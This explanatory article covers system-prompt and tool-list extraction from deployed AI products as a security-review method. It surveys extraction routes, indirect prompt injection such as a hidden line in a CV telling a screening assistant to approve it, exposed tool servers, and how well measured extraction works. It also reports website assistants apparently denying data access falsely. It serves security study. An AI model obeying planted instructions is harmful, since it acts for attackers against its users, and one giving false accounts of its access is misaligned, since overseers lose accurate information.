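# Extracting Tool Lists and System Prompts from Deployed AI Products as a Method of Security Review

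## What are system prompts and tool lists, and why would a security reviewer want them?

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a language model before the user's first message. It sets the assistant's name and tone, lists what the assistant should refuse, and explains how to use any other software the company has connected to it. The model also receives a tool list, which describes each action it may request, such as searching the web or sending an email. Users normally see neither. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) calls the system prompt the main control that product teams have over an application built on a language model, and notes that vendors rarely publish it.

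Security researchers recover this text anyway, which is called extraction. They want it because it describes, mostly in plain language, what a product can access and what it can do with that access. How much a reviewer can conclude from the text depends on how the product uses it, so this section starts with the parts of a deployed assistant.

### What the model receives

A chatbot or coding agent consists of a model and a lot of ordinary software around it. The model takes a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for words or pieces of words) and produces the tokens that come next. It retains nothing from the previous request, so the surrounding software must assemble and supply everything the model needs each time the user sends a message.

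*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this assembly for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. A system message comes first, with content controlled by OpenAI's server, followed by the tool list and then instructions written for the particular model. Next the software adds a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions the user has saved, and a short note giving the current folder and the type of command line. The user's typed message comes last. Every item has one of four roles, in this order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. As the conversation goes on, the software appends the model's replies and the results of its actions, and sends the whole text again each time.

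Some products also search a company's files and add the passages they find to the request (retrieved material), or store notes from earlier conversations and add those (memory). Hidden context is everything in the assembled text that the user does not see. A user's short question is often only a tiny part of the text the model works from.

### A tool definition, field by field

Each entry in a tool list is a tool definition. The one below is invented, for an assistant that looks after a calendar:

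```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Adds an event to the user's calendar. Use it when the user asks to schedule something. Guests receive an email with the title and notes. It cannot change an existing event.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title":  {"type": "string"},
      "start":  {"type": "string", "description": "e.g. 2026-12-14T15:00"},
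      "guests": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "description": "Email addresses"},
      "notes":  {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["title", "start"]
  }
}
```

The name is what the model writes to request the action. The description explains what the action does and when to use it. The parameters are the values the model supplies, each with a type, and the last line lists the required ones. If the user asks for a dentist's appointment on Monday at three, the model can supply a title and a start time and omit the guests and notes. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that the model decides whether to call the tool based on the user's request and the tool's description. It also warns that some models will guess a missing value where others would ask for it.

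Field names differ slightly between vendors (Anthropic calls the parameters field `input_schema`), but the pattern is nearly universal. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets outside software provide tools to an assistant, uses it too.

The description is the field to read most closely. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks developers for at least three or four sentences on each tool, covering when to use it, when not to, and what it leaves out. OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the text the model gets. A developer who follows this advice will write a fairly candid account of the tool, including its side effects. In the calendar example, the sentence about guests receiving an email is there because the model needs it to use the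 tool sensibly, but it also describes a side effect that a security reviewer would look for.

A tool list can also change from one request to the next. OpenAI suggests making fewer than twenty functions available at the start of a turn, and lets developers hold back the rest until the model searches for them. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may offer different tools to accounts with different permissions, and may change its list during a conversation. So a list that someone recovers from one account at one time may be incomplete for that account and wrong for another.

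### Who carries out the action

The model cannot add an event to a calendar itself. It can only produce text, in this case a structured request that names `create_event` and gives the values. The surrounding software reads the request, contacts the calendar service, and appends the result to the conversation. The model then receives the longer text and either writes its reply or requests another action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The code for some tools, such as web search, runs on Anthropic's servers, but for most others it runs in the developer's application. When a developer supplies a tool, the model receives the tool's definition and results but never its code.

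A developer can have software refuse a model's tool request before it is executed. Suppose a company does not want its assistant to invite outsiders to meetings. It can write in the system prompt that the assistant must never add guests from other organisations, or it can program the calendar software to reject any address outside the company's domain. The prompt instruction works only when the model complies with it, while the software check, if programmed correctly, enforces the restriction whatever the model writes.

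Products often combine instructions in the prompt with enforcement in code. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that prompt instructions influence what the model attempts, but the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. The program checks each call against the rules that deny, then those that require the user's approval, then those that allow. A rule that denies an entire tool removes its definition from the text sent to the model. A narrower rule leaves the definition in place and blocks only the calls that violate it. In Codex, likewise, the message about writable folders describes a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, and the sandbox itself enforces the restrictions. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools from Model Context Protocol servers must enforce their own guardrails.

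If a recovered prompt says that the assistant cannot delete files, the text alone does not show a reviewer whether the software enforces that limit. The line may summarise a real check elsewhere in the software, or it may be the only protection the files have. Because of this second possibility, OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in an industry list of risks, tells developers to enforce authorisation outside the model. Even a real check can be narrower than it looks. Anthropic cautions that a rule against a particular shell command covers the form the model usually writes, and recommends a sandbox when the restriction has to hold.

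### Why the model can repeat its instructions

The model receives the system prompt, the tool list and the user's words as one sequence of tokens. OpenAI describes its functions as "injected into the system message". Anthropic's interface builds a single prompt from the tool definitions, some settings and the developer's system prompt. A model that can quote or summarise a document the user has pasted in can therefore do the same with the instructions that come before it. The roles affect how much weight the model gives to each part, but it can still read all of them.

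This also limits what a reviewer can extract through conversation, because the model can repeat only what entered the sequence. The sequence doesn't include a tool's source code or the permission checks on the vendor's servers, so the model's answers about them are guesses.

Vendors can train a model not to reveal its instructions. The October edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, compares a model in this situation to a high-integrity employee who protects confidential information. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and disclosure of the confidential text. The model may lie only to protect instructions that someone has explicitly marked as confidential. If a developer just tells the model to avoid a certain word and a user asks about it, the model should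 answer truthfully. The Model Spec describes desired behaviour but does not guarantee it, and OpenAI accepts that a determined adversary could reconstruct a confidential text through repeated probing.

### Instructions from strangers

A model that does not separate its instructions from other text can obey instructions that someone has planted in a web page, file or message. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it is a worse problem than revealing too much, because the attacker needs no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an assistant to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the assistant to approve the application, and the model acts on it as if the recruiter had written it.

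SQL injection, an older flaw, lets an attacker type text into a web form and have a database run it as a command. Developers largely fixed it by keeping commands and data separate inside the database engine. David C argues in the post that nobody can apply the same fix to a language model, because the model has no internal separation to enforce and only predicts the next token. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking outside material as data, makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. He advises developers to assume that outsiders can mislead the model, and to limit the damage with ordinary software. He also recommends a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Under this rule, an assistant reading email from strangers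 would lose access to any tool that one wouldn't give a stranger.

On this view, the worst case for a product is roughly what an attacker could do with its tools directly, so a reviewer cannot estimate it without knowing what the tools are. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider could influence it or get something out of it. If an assistant summarises a user's email, the inbox is part of its attack surface, because anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model. An outbound channel is any tool or feature that can send data to an outside party. Even the calendar tool above is an outbound channel, because creating an event with an outside guest and private information in the notes would email that information to the guest. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing the user what a tool call contains before it is sent, to prevent such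 leaks, and always letting a person refuse the call.

### Why vendors withhold the text and reviewers want it

One worry is that a competitor could use a leaked system prompt to imitate a product. *PSM* (2025), a paper on shielding prompts from extraction, describes the prompt as the "secret sauce" that turns a general model into a specialised product. If two companies can rent the same model, the prompt may account for much of the difference between their products. Another worry is misuse. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) warns that a leaked prompt can help people evade a product's policies or impersonate its brand. Both papers are about extraction, so there was some reason to stress the value of what it recovers.

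Companies may also keep prompts secret to avoid embarrassment, though this motive is harder to document. In May 2025, Breunig wrote that some lines in a recovered prompt for Anthropic's assistant Claude looked like "hotfixes" for known weaknesses. One told the model to number the letters of a word before counting them, a task chatbots often got wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec gives a hypothetical in which a developer tells an assistant based on GPT-4 to deflect questions about the model. OpenAI has the assistant comply, but notes that misleading people this way may break its usage policies. A company could have ordinary commercial reasons to write either instruction and still not want it quoted.

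An outside reviewer usually can't read an AI product's source code. The model and most of the software run on the vendor's machines, and the reviewer gets only a chat window. When an auditor can't see an ordinary program's code, the next best thing is its configuration. A web server's settings, for example, show which folders it serves, which ports it listens on and which other systems it contacts. Patsakis and colleagues place recovered prompts closer to configuration files than to statements of values, and MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists system prompts and tool settings among the files that adversaries collect to learn what an agent can do. Willison (2024), welcoming Anthropic's decision to publish the prompts of its chat assistants, remarked that such texts can act a little like documentation that providers never thought to publish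 elsewhere.

A tool list resembles a web server's configuration more closely than a system prompt does. A server configured to use one port listens on that port, and a product's software will generally run only the tools that its developers have connected. But the model may follow an instruction in the system prompt at first and ignore it later, for example after reading an email that contains malicious instructions.

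## By what routes does the hidden text become known?

Extraction first attracted wide attention in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chat mode to its Bing search engine. Kevin Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, got the chatbot to print the rules Microsoft had given it. The rules named the chatbot Sydney and forbade it to disclose that name. They also required it to refuse anyone who asked to see or change them, because they were "confidential and permanent". Willison (2023) quoted this wording the next day.

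People had already done this to less famous products. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside showed how a user's text could override the instructions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Willison named the weakness prompt injection, and the blogger Shawn Wang used it to expose the prompts behind Notion AI, a writing assistant.

The chatbot could have invented the plausible rules in Liu's text, but a second student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same list by a different method. A news report preserved in the AI Incident Database treated this as confirmation that the model had not made the list up, since two invented lists would be unlikely to match. The following week, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told a reporter that the rules were genuine, though vendors rarely confirm a leak so plainly.

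That July, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure extraction systematically. They pointed out that people who reported leaks rarely had the real hidden text to compare with their copy. So they placed prompts they already knew behind 11 language models and compared the extracted text with the originals. Later researchers automated the work, and in *Just Ask* (2026) coding agents extract the prompts. Both studies extract the text from the model itself, but several other routes bypass the model.

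| Route | What it yields | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the assistant | Tool names, often the full wording, sometimes a paraphrase | An ordinary account | Tools not yet loaded; anything the model refuses to repeat |
| Reading installed software or its traffic | Exact wording | A copy of the program on one's own machine | Text that stays on the vendor's servers |
| Reading open-source code | Exact wording, with a dated history of changes | None | Text that stays on the vendor's servers |
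| A vendor's mistake | Exact wording, sometimes the source code too | A public link, while it works | Later versions; whatever the exposed files leave out |
| Querying a tool server | Exact tool definitions | A network connection, sometimes a login | The system prompt; the product's built-in tools |
| Inference from behaviour | The gist of an instruction | An ordinary account | The wording; any instruction with no visible effect |

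### Asking the assistant

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat product but leaves out the tool descriptions. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, considers these arguably more important for anyone who wants to make full use of the product. He got them by asking Claude, which listed 23 tools, and he shared a transcript with their descriptions and parameters. The names alone are useful to a security reviewer. They suggest that the product can run commands (`bash_tool`), search the user's earlier conversations (`conversation_search`, `recent_chats`) and retrieve web pages (`web_fetch`). Other names, such as `recipe_display_v0`, look harmless.

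One of the 23 tools is `tool_search`, which suggests that the list is incomplete. According to the prompt Anthropic published for the same model, a tool may be "available but deferred", and Claude should run a search before concluding that it lacks an ability. Claude may not mention a deferred tool when a user asks for a list, so it is safest to treat 23 as a minimum.

It can be hard to tell where an assistant's answer came from, even when the answer is long and detailed. Willison's *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, an archive page of his blog, covers a case from July 2025 involving Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of xAI's chatbot. An anonymous user reported that the chatbot refused to show its system prompt, although xAI had said that it did not protect its prompts. Willison first took this for a deliberate block, then learned that the web page might be failing to display text that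 contained certain tags. He later added that Grok could search the web, so any prompt it did print might be the one for ordinary Grok 4, found online. He concluded that nobody outside the company could tell.

### Reading the software or its traffic

MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* describes how an intruder on someone else's system can learn how an agent is set up, either by asking it or by opening its configuration files or dashboards. A reviewer can do something similar with a program installed on their own computer, if the program contains its prompts.

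Claude Code's prompts are in the very large file of compressed code that Anthropic distributes through npm, a public software registry for developers. Piebald, a company that makes tools for AI developers, runs a script that extracts the prompts from this file and posts them online within minutes of each release. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* covered 216 versions by 22 June 2026, with a log of what changed in each.

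The archive shows that the "system prompt" of such a product consists of many separate texts. Piebald counted 515 in June, including tool descriptions, instructions for helper agents, and prompts for small jobs such as titling a conversation. Two of the longest, at 7,776 and 8,875 tokens, are for a security monitor that judges whether the coding agent's actions are safe. Because the monitor is a separate agent, someone who questioned the main assistant would probably never have seen them.

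Piebald says the texts are "guaranteed to be exactly what Claude Code uses". That is fair for the wording of each part, since the script copies it from the program, but it doesn't show that the archive is complete. Earlier in June the archive had 350 texts, and Piebald added the other 165 by widening its coverage, so close to a third of the June total had been missing. The program also includes many parts only under certain settings, and fills in some values, such as the names of available helper agents, when it runs. Piebald expects these values to change a text's length by no more than about twenty tokens, but a reader of the archive still can't be sure which parts Claude Code sent to the model in a given session.

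Watching the traffic between the program and the vendor fills that gap. In October 2025 Willison intercepted the Claude Code system prompt and found an instruction to consult Anthropic's online documentation when a user asks about Claude Code. An intercepted request contains everything the program sent on that occasion, in order and with the values filled in. It omits text that the program would send only under other settings, so a thorough reviewer would want both the archive and the traffic.

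Neither method helps much with an ordinary web chatbot, because the vendor's servers usually assemble the text and the user's browser sends little more than the latest message.

### Open-source products

Some vendors publish their program's code, which makes this work unnecessary. Mistral, a French AI company, released its coding agent Vibe in December 2025 under a licence that lets anyone read and reuse the source. Willison found its main prompts in separate, readable text files. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI, whose instructions for the model GPT-5.5 include a rule against mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons and pigeons unless they are relevant.

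Reading prompts that a vendor has published alongside its code isn't strictly extraction, but it shows a reviewer when each line changed and which code uses it, which the other routes seldom do. When OpenAI added a feature in April 2026 that keeps Codex working until it reaches a goal or runs out of budget, Willison could see that the feature consisted mainly of two new prompt files, which the software adds at the end of each turn. A reviewer who had only the text of those prompts would have to guess when the model receives them.

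The code may still leave out part of what the model reads, such as the system message that OpenAI's server controls in Codex. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* describes OpenAI as opening only selected parts of the software around its models, and attributes this to a commercial bet that the advantage lies in the model and its distribution rather than in this code.

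### Exposure by mistake

eWeek was drawing a contrast with Anthropic, which had just published comparable code by accident. On 31 March 2026 the company released a routine update of Claude Code that included a file meant for internal debugging. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, which held the full source code of the program in nearly 2,000 files. Chaofan Shou found it quickly, and within hours copies were all over GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. It was the second such leak in just over a year.

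An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the exposure, calling it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach," and said that no customer data or credentials were exposed. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) reports that the leak totaled 512,000 lines and included system prompts.

The prompts were probably the least important part of the leak, since Willison had already read the main one from his own traffic five months earlier. Outsiders could not easily read the code around them before, and a reviewer can use it to check whether the program enforces a limit that the prompt only states. The leak also had dozens of switches for features that looked finished but that Anthropic had not released, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. A tool behind a disabled switch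 isn't part of the attack surface yet, though it is a good hint about where to look later.

A leak of this kind also becomes outdated quickly. The faulty release was version 2.1.88, and less than three months later Piebald's archive had reached version 2.1.186.

The other well-known mistake was on Grok's website, which 404 Media reported was exposing the prompts for Grok's personas, the characters users can choose to talk to. The OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) dates the report to 18 August 2025. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* mentions a romantic anime companion named Ani, a doctor, a therapist, and a conspiracy theorist whose prompt includes the line "You are a crazy conspiracist." The OECD, which keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, classed the exposure as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had confirmed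 any harm.

xAI wrote this text itself, and reading it took no special access. But a persona prompt mostly sets character and tone. The public may learn a good deal from it about a company's judgement, while a security reviewer learns very little about what the product can do.

### Tool servers that list their tools

For a reviewer who cares mainly about tools, the most direct source may be a tool server. The Model Context Protocol (2025) defines a standard way for a product to find out what a server offers. It requires a server that supports tools to declare this. The product then sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. The wording is exact because the exchange doesn't rely on a language model to recall or disclose it.

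Anyone who can connect to the server can send the same request, unless the operator requires a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) notes that the protocol does not require one by default. Censys, which scans the internet commercially, found 12,520 MCP services open to the internet on 28 April 2026. The largest group, 1,776 services, dealt with data and knowledge and included tools that query a database directly. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports an earlier, smaller survey in which the security company Knostic located 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without authentication.

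Headline counts like these need care because many of the servers are short-lived or experimental. *Exposed by Design* (2026) starts from more than 21,000 instances detectable on the public internet, but it confirmed only 640 as production servers and actively tested 414. Of those tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common login standard, although a server without OAuth may still use some other kind of key. Within three days, between one round of measurement and the next, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared, so a tool list from such a server may well describe something that no longer exists by the time anyone reads it.

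A recent change to the protocol should make the lists somewhat more dependable. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's tool list no longer varies between connections under the revision of 28 July 2026, so two reviewers with the same permissions should get the same list. Granados (2026), writing that September, treats this revision as the latest version and calls it a break with earlier practice. The change may take a while to have an effect, since in April 89.4% of the services Censys observed were still using a version from March 2025, though a newer one had come out in November.

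A server's tool list covers only that server's tools, not the tools the vendor built into the product or the system prompt with its advice on when to use each tool. It also doesn't show which products connect to the server, or whether a given product passes all of the server's tools to its model.

### Inference from behaviour

Sometimes a model won't repeat its instructions, but its answers show that they exist. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, where developers normally expect to supply the system prompt themselves. He hadn't supplied one, but the model still gave the right date. It couldn't have learned that day's date in training, so OpenAI must have been adding it to the model's input. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

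Willison could learn no more than that from the model's behaviour alone. Another user, Tommy Hughes, got the model to print what looked like the full hidden text, including a setting of 3 out of 10 for how wordy its answers should be. Willison couldn't reproduce this, but he suspected the text was accurate because a similar one had leaked from ChatGPT before. He also asked GPT-5 about the setting, using its odd name from Hughes's text, and the model answered that it was about three out of ten. This supports Hughes's text less than it seems to, because the question had already given the model the name, and a low number was not hard to guess for a model that tends to answer briefly.

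Inferring a prompt from a model's behaviour can also go wrong, because training and the model's own reasoning affect that behaviour too. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, asked about a controversial topic, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before it answered. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion of its own but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. If that is right, the searches did not come from a hidden instruction to follow Musk's views, though it would have been natural to infer one. xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers should not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

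A more systematic version of the method starts with a good guess and tests it. To identify the model behind a service, Zhang and colleagues gave their reconstruction of the hidden prompt to several candidate models and picked the one whose answers were closest to the service's. They identified the right model for 71.7% of 60 test services built on six models, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing. The test was controlled and used short prompts. With a commercial product that has tools, memory and a prompt of many thousands of words, there would be more reasons for the two sets of answers to differ.

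### The public collections

Most people who read a recovered prompt found it in one of several collections that volunteers keep on GitHub, rather than by using any of these routes themselves. An early collection, described in SourcePulse's *leaked-system-prompts*, dates from about 2023 and has 14,611 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

The most popular collection, system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools, began in March 2025 according to Star History's *x1xhlol/system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools*, and had 144,700 stars by mid-November 2026. It covers about thirty products, mostly coding tools, and includes their tool definitions as well as their prompts. Its popularity doesn't show that it is well maintained, since Trendshift's *x1xhlol/system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools* recorded 1,196 new stars but only one accepted contribution in the 61 days to 15 November. Another collection,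 system_prompts_leaks, has about 70,000 stars and looks more current. Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks* shows additions from October 2026 for ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Muse agent.

Patsakis and colleagues gathered four collections in June and July 2026 and took more files from system_prompts_leaks (231) than from the more popular collection (112). They took another 66 from CL4R1T4S and 30 from a fourth collection. After excluding material that wasn't a prompt and accounting for duplicates, they had about 370 distinct documents from 62 vendors. The excluded material included tool definitions without instructions, so the collections offer a security reviewer somewhat more than that total suggests. Another study, *AISPA* (2026), drew 88 product prompts from six collections, and the largest share, 28, came from one that Patsakis and colleagues did not use.

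A collection of leaked prompts can supply what a vendor's own publication omits. When Anthropic published the prompts for Claude 4 in May 2025, it left out the tool instructions, so Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, used a leaked copy kept by the pseudonymous collector Pliny. The instructions for web search alone came to 6,471 tokens and included a rule that Claude should scale its effort to the question, from no searches to more than five. They did not name the search engine, so Willison had to guess which one Claude used.

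The collections also include prompts that developers published themselves, although people usually call the contents leaked. The most popular collection includes prompts from open-source products, and 31 of the 407 files in Patsakis and colleagues' corpus are copies of prompts that Anthropic published. The other 376 came from extraction or from volunteers' reconstructions, and the researchers could not verify whether they are accurate, complete or correctly dated.

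## How well does extraction work, and how can a result be checked?

Researchers test the accuracy of extraction in two ways. Some give a model a known text and compare the extracted text with it. Others study real products and rely on indirect signs that a result is right, such as agreement between several attempts. Although these signs are easy to collect, they are also easy to misread, and some of the best-known success rates depend on them.

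### A secret planted on purpose

The cleanest recent test is *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026), which covered 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model got a short system prompt containing a random code of 16 letters and digits and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to extract the code through conversation, and only an exact match counted as a success.

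There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes of that length, so a model can't produce the right one by making it up. The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82%. Of the other 18%, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list 50 models as still pending and discarded 17, so these models haven't been shown to be secure.

A captured code shows that a model followed a user's request over its standing instructions at least once, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could reproduce a 10,000-word system prompt. An extracted prompt of that length can also be partly right, whereas a code is either right or wrong. For example, the prompt might have the right substance but the wrong wording, or be perfect except for a missing tool list.

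Zhang and colleagues used two measures of success in their 2023 tests. The strict one required every sentence of the real prompt to appear word for word. The looser one required 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the right order, with gaps allowed. GPT-4's success rate was 63% by the strict measure and 86% by the looser one. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, on one set of prompts, the rates were 14% and 77%. In both cases, most of the texts that failed the strict measure passed the looser one, so a reviewer could still have used them.

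### What website assistants say about themselves

Researchers chose the prompts used in those experiments. Akamai, which sells internet security services, tested assistants already running on more than 170 public websites. It picked the sites from a Cisco ranking of the 500,000 most popular and included only assistants from specialist chatbot vendors, which it expected to be better protected than home-made ones. Its testers asked short, plain questions and did not try to trick the assistants or get their system prompts.

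| Topic of the question | Replies that answered it | What those answers contained |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Tasks, products and workflows |
| What it must refuse | 40% | Types of forbidden request |
| Searching documents or a knowledge base | 54% | All said yes |
| Automatic intake of tickets or documentation | 56% | 37% said yes, about 21% of all replies |
| Access to private or confidential data | 73% | None said yes |
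| Acting through connected tools | 45% | 24% said yes, about 11% of all replies |

Akamai counted a success whenever the assistant answered the question, whatever the answer was. Someone who saw only the 45% for tools might conclude that nearly half of these assistants had revealed a tool, when the share that admitted having any was about 11%. (In a smaller group that the testers asked for a list of tools, half produced something like one.)

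All the responses behind the 73% for confidential data were denials, and some were probably false. The testers examined certain assistants by hand and concluded that these assistants must have had sensitive data to do the jobs they had described. A false denial therefore counts as a success in this survey, just as a true admission does.

Akamai calls its results a lower bound on what a patient attacker could learn. That description is reasonable for the number of answers but not for the number of correct answers, because an assistant may claim an ability it doesn't have. A chatbot trained on customer-service conversations could easily offer to check an order without having access to the order system. Akamai also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells Firewall for AI, a product meant to detect this sort of questioning.

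### Forty-one successes out of 41

*Just Ask*, in which coding agents do the extracting, reports success with all 41 models tested. The agent works from a fixed list of 28 strategies, half of which use a single message and half a longer conversation. It favours strategies that have worked on the current model but still tries those it has used less, and it can make up to 20 attempts per model. Thirty-three of the 41 models responded to a single request.

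The agent never sees the real prompt, so it judges its results by whether they agree with one another. To measure this, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers (3,072 in this case) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of texts A and B is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖)

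Two texts with the same list score 1. The consistency score averages two comparisons, one between repeated uses of the same strategy and one between different strategies. Extraction from a model counts as successful if this score is at least 0.7.

All 41 models pass at a threshold of 0.7. The success rate would fall to 90% at 0.75, 73% at 0.80, and 46% at 0.85. The researchers chose 0.7 after looking at how the scores were distributed, so the 100% success rate depends a good deal on that choice.

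Their grading of the recovered texts is more informative. They class 2% as verbatim, 29% as strong paraphrases with specific rules, and 68% as weak paraphrases, which works out to one, 12 and 28 models. The verbatim text came from Grok. A weak paraphrase gives the assistant's basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless, most of which a security reviewer could have written without contacting the model.

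A smaller experiment on five real assistants matters more to a reviewer. The recovered text had an average similarity of 0.703 to the reference. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, scored 0.872, and Codex CLI scored 0.671. Both are open source, so the real prompts were available for comparison. Cursor, Perplexity Sonar and Copilot CLI are closed products and scored between 0.621 and 0.680. Those three scores deserve more caution because there is no public source code to confirm the reference.

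The elaborate strategies also helped less than one might expect. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known system prompt, an agent that simply asked for it scored 0.801 in three attempts, while the full system scored 0.756. With ten attempts, the full system reached 0.889 and the simple agent stayed at 0.801.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A language model with no hidden instructions can still describe the instructions that an AI assistant would typically have. Because it produces likely text, it will tend to describe them in much the same way each time. *Just Ask* illustrates its score with an unnamed model's answers under two strategies. Both answers say that a company made the assistant, that it tries to be helpful, honest and safe, and that it declines harmful requests. They score 0.891, although almost any chatbot could have given either answer.

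Many of the 41 targets may have had no product prompt. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, where the developer normally supplies the system prompt. Some vendors still add a little text of their own, as OpenAI did with the date for GPT-5, but others may add nothing. If there is no prompt to extract, a consistent answer reflects what the model learned in training.

Eleven of the study's 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never named the right one under any strategy. It is hard to believe that so many companies wrote system prompts crediting a rival. The researchers plausibly attribute the errors to training data that included the output of other companies' models. If they are right, at least part of the "extracted" text in those cases did not come from a system prompt, yet all 11 still count as successes.

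The researchers acknowledge that for targets without a public reference, the score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". They defend it as a useful stand-in, mainly with three results:

- The text recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published, and it reproduced details such as the tags around the policy section.
- The text recovered from one of Claude Code's helper agents had a similarity of 0.94 to the copy Piebald had taken from the program's code. Both include the same strict ban on creating, changing or deleting files.
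- In conversations where the researchers knew the real prompt, the consistency score rose and fell with similarity to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.94.

These are good results, and the Claude Code match is especially persuasive because Piebald's copy didn't depend on a model's answers. Grok is less representative, because it was the only one of the 41 models to give its text verbatim, and xAI had already put its prompts on GitHub, so they could have been in the model's training data. But all three products had a real hidden prompt, so these results can't show how the score behaves when there isn't one, and many of the models behind the 100% may not have one.

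The older work behind this kind of check has the same gap, because every target in it had a hidden prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to judge each one by how well it agreed with the others. When this model was confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for most targets and 80% of the time for the weakest. A reviewer who can access the product's underlying model directly can run a simple control by asking it for its system prompt too. If it gives roughly the same text, that text probably didn't come from the product.

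### What would two unrelated prompts score?

An average similarity of 0.703 is hard to interpret without knowing what two prompts for different products would score, which may be quite high. Patsakis and colleagues compared 95 representative prompts from their corpus. The prompts for the coding agents Devin and Amp scored 0.915 for similarity of meaning, and those for Devin and GitHub's Copilot CLI scored 0.893, although neither pair shared more than a trace of wording. These pairs were among the closest, and the researchers used a different embedding model, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those in *Just Ask*. Still, two prompts can score near 0.9 with little more in common than that both instruct a coding agent.

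*LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a worse failure of embedding similarity. The hidden prompt told a model to act as an AI-assisted doctor and diagnose patients. The model disclosed none of the prompt, but started playing the part and offered to help with a diagnosis using imaging software and physical examinations. Because the reply covered the same subject as the prompt, its embedding similarity was 0.945, higher than that of two replies in the same comparison that did reveal their prompts (0.900 and 0.890). A human rater gave it 0.2 out of 1. Nie and colleagues chose these three examples to promote their own word-based measure, so the examples show how bad such an error can be, but not how often such errors happen.

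The missing baseline also affects how to interpret the defence experiment in *Just Ask*, which tested extraction of known prompts from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. With no defence, the recovered text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the real prompt. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced this to 0.676, a drop of 6.0%. A longer instruction describing the known extraction strategies and how to respond to them reduced it to 0.587, a drop of 18.4%. Because every model stayed above 0.5, *Just Ask* concludes that an attacker could still learn a substantial amount.

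Those percentages use a baseline of zero, but someone who had learned nothing about the prompt would probably score much higher. If a generic guess at the prompt would score 0.5, the longer instruction removed about 60% of extraction's gain over the guess, and Claude's score of 0.507 would be practically worthless to an attacker. The data are also consistent with a guess scoring only 0.2, in which case the same instruction removed about a quarter of the gain.

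Another reason to doubt the effect of the plain instruction is that more than half of the average drop came from Grok, while Claude's score rose slightly with the instruction, from 0.600 to 0.616. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that defensive instructions are effective. The findings may differ because an agent that keeps changing its approach is harder to resist than a fixed set of requests, but the two studies also used different models and prompts.

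### Counting shared words

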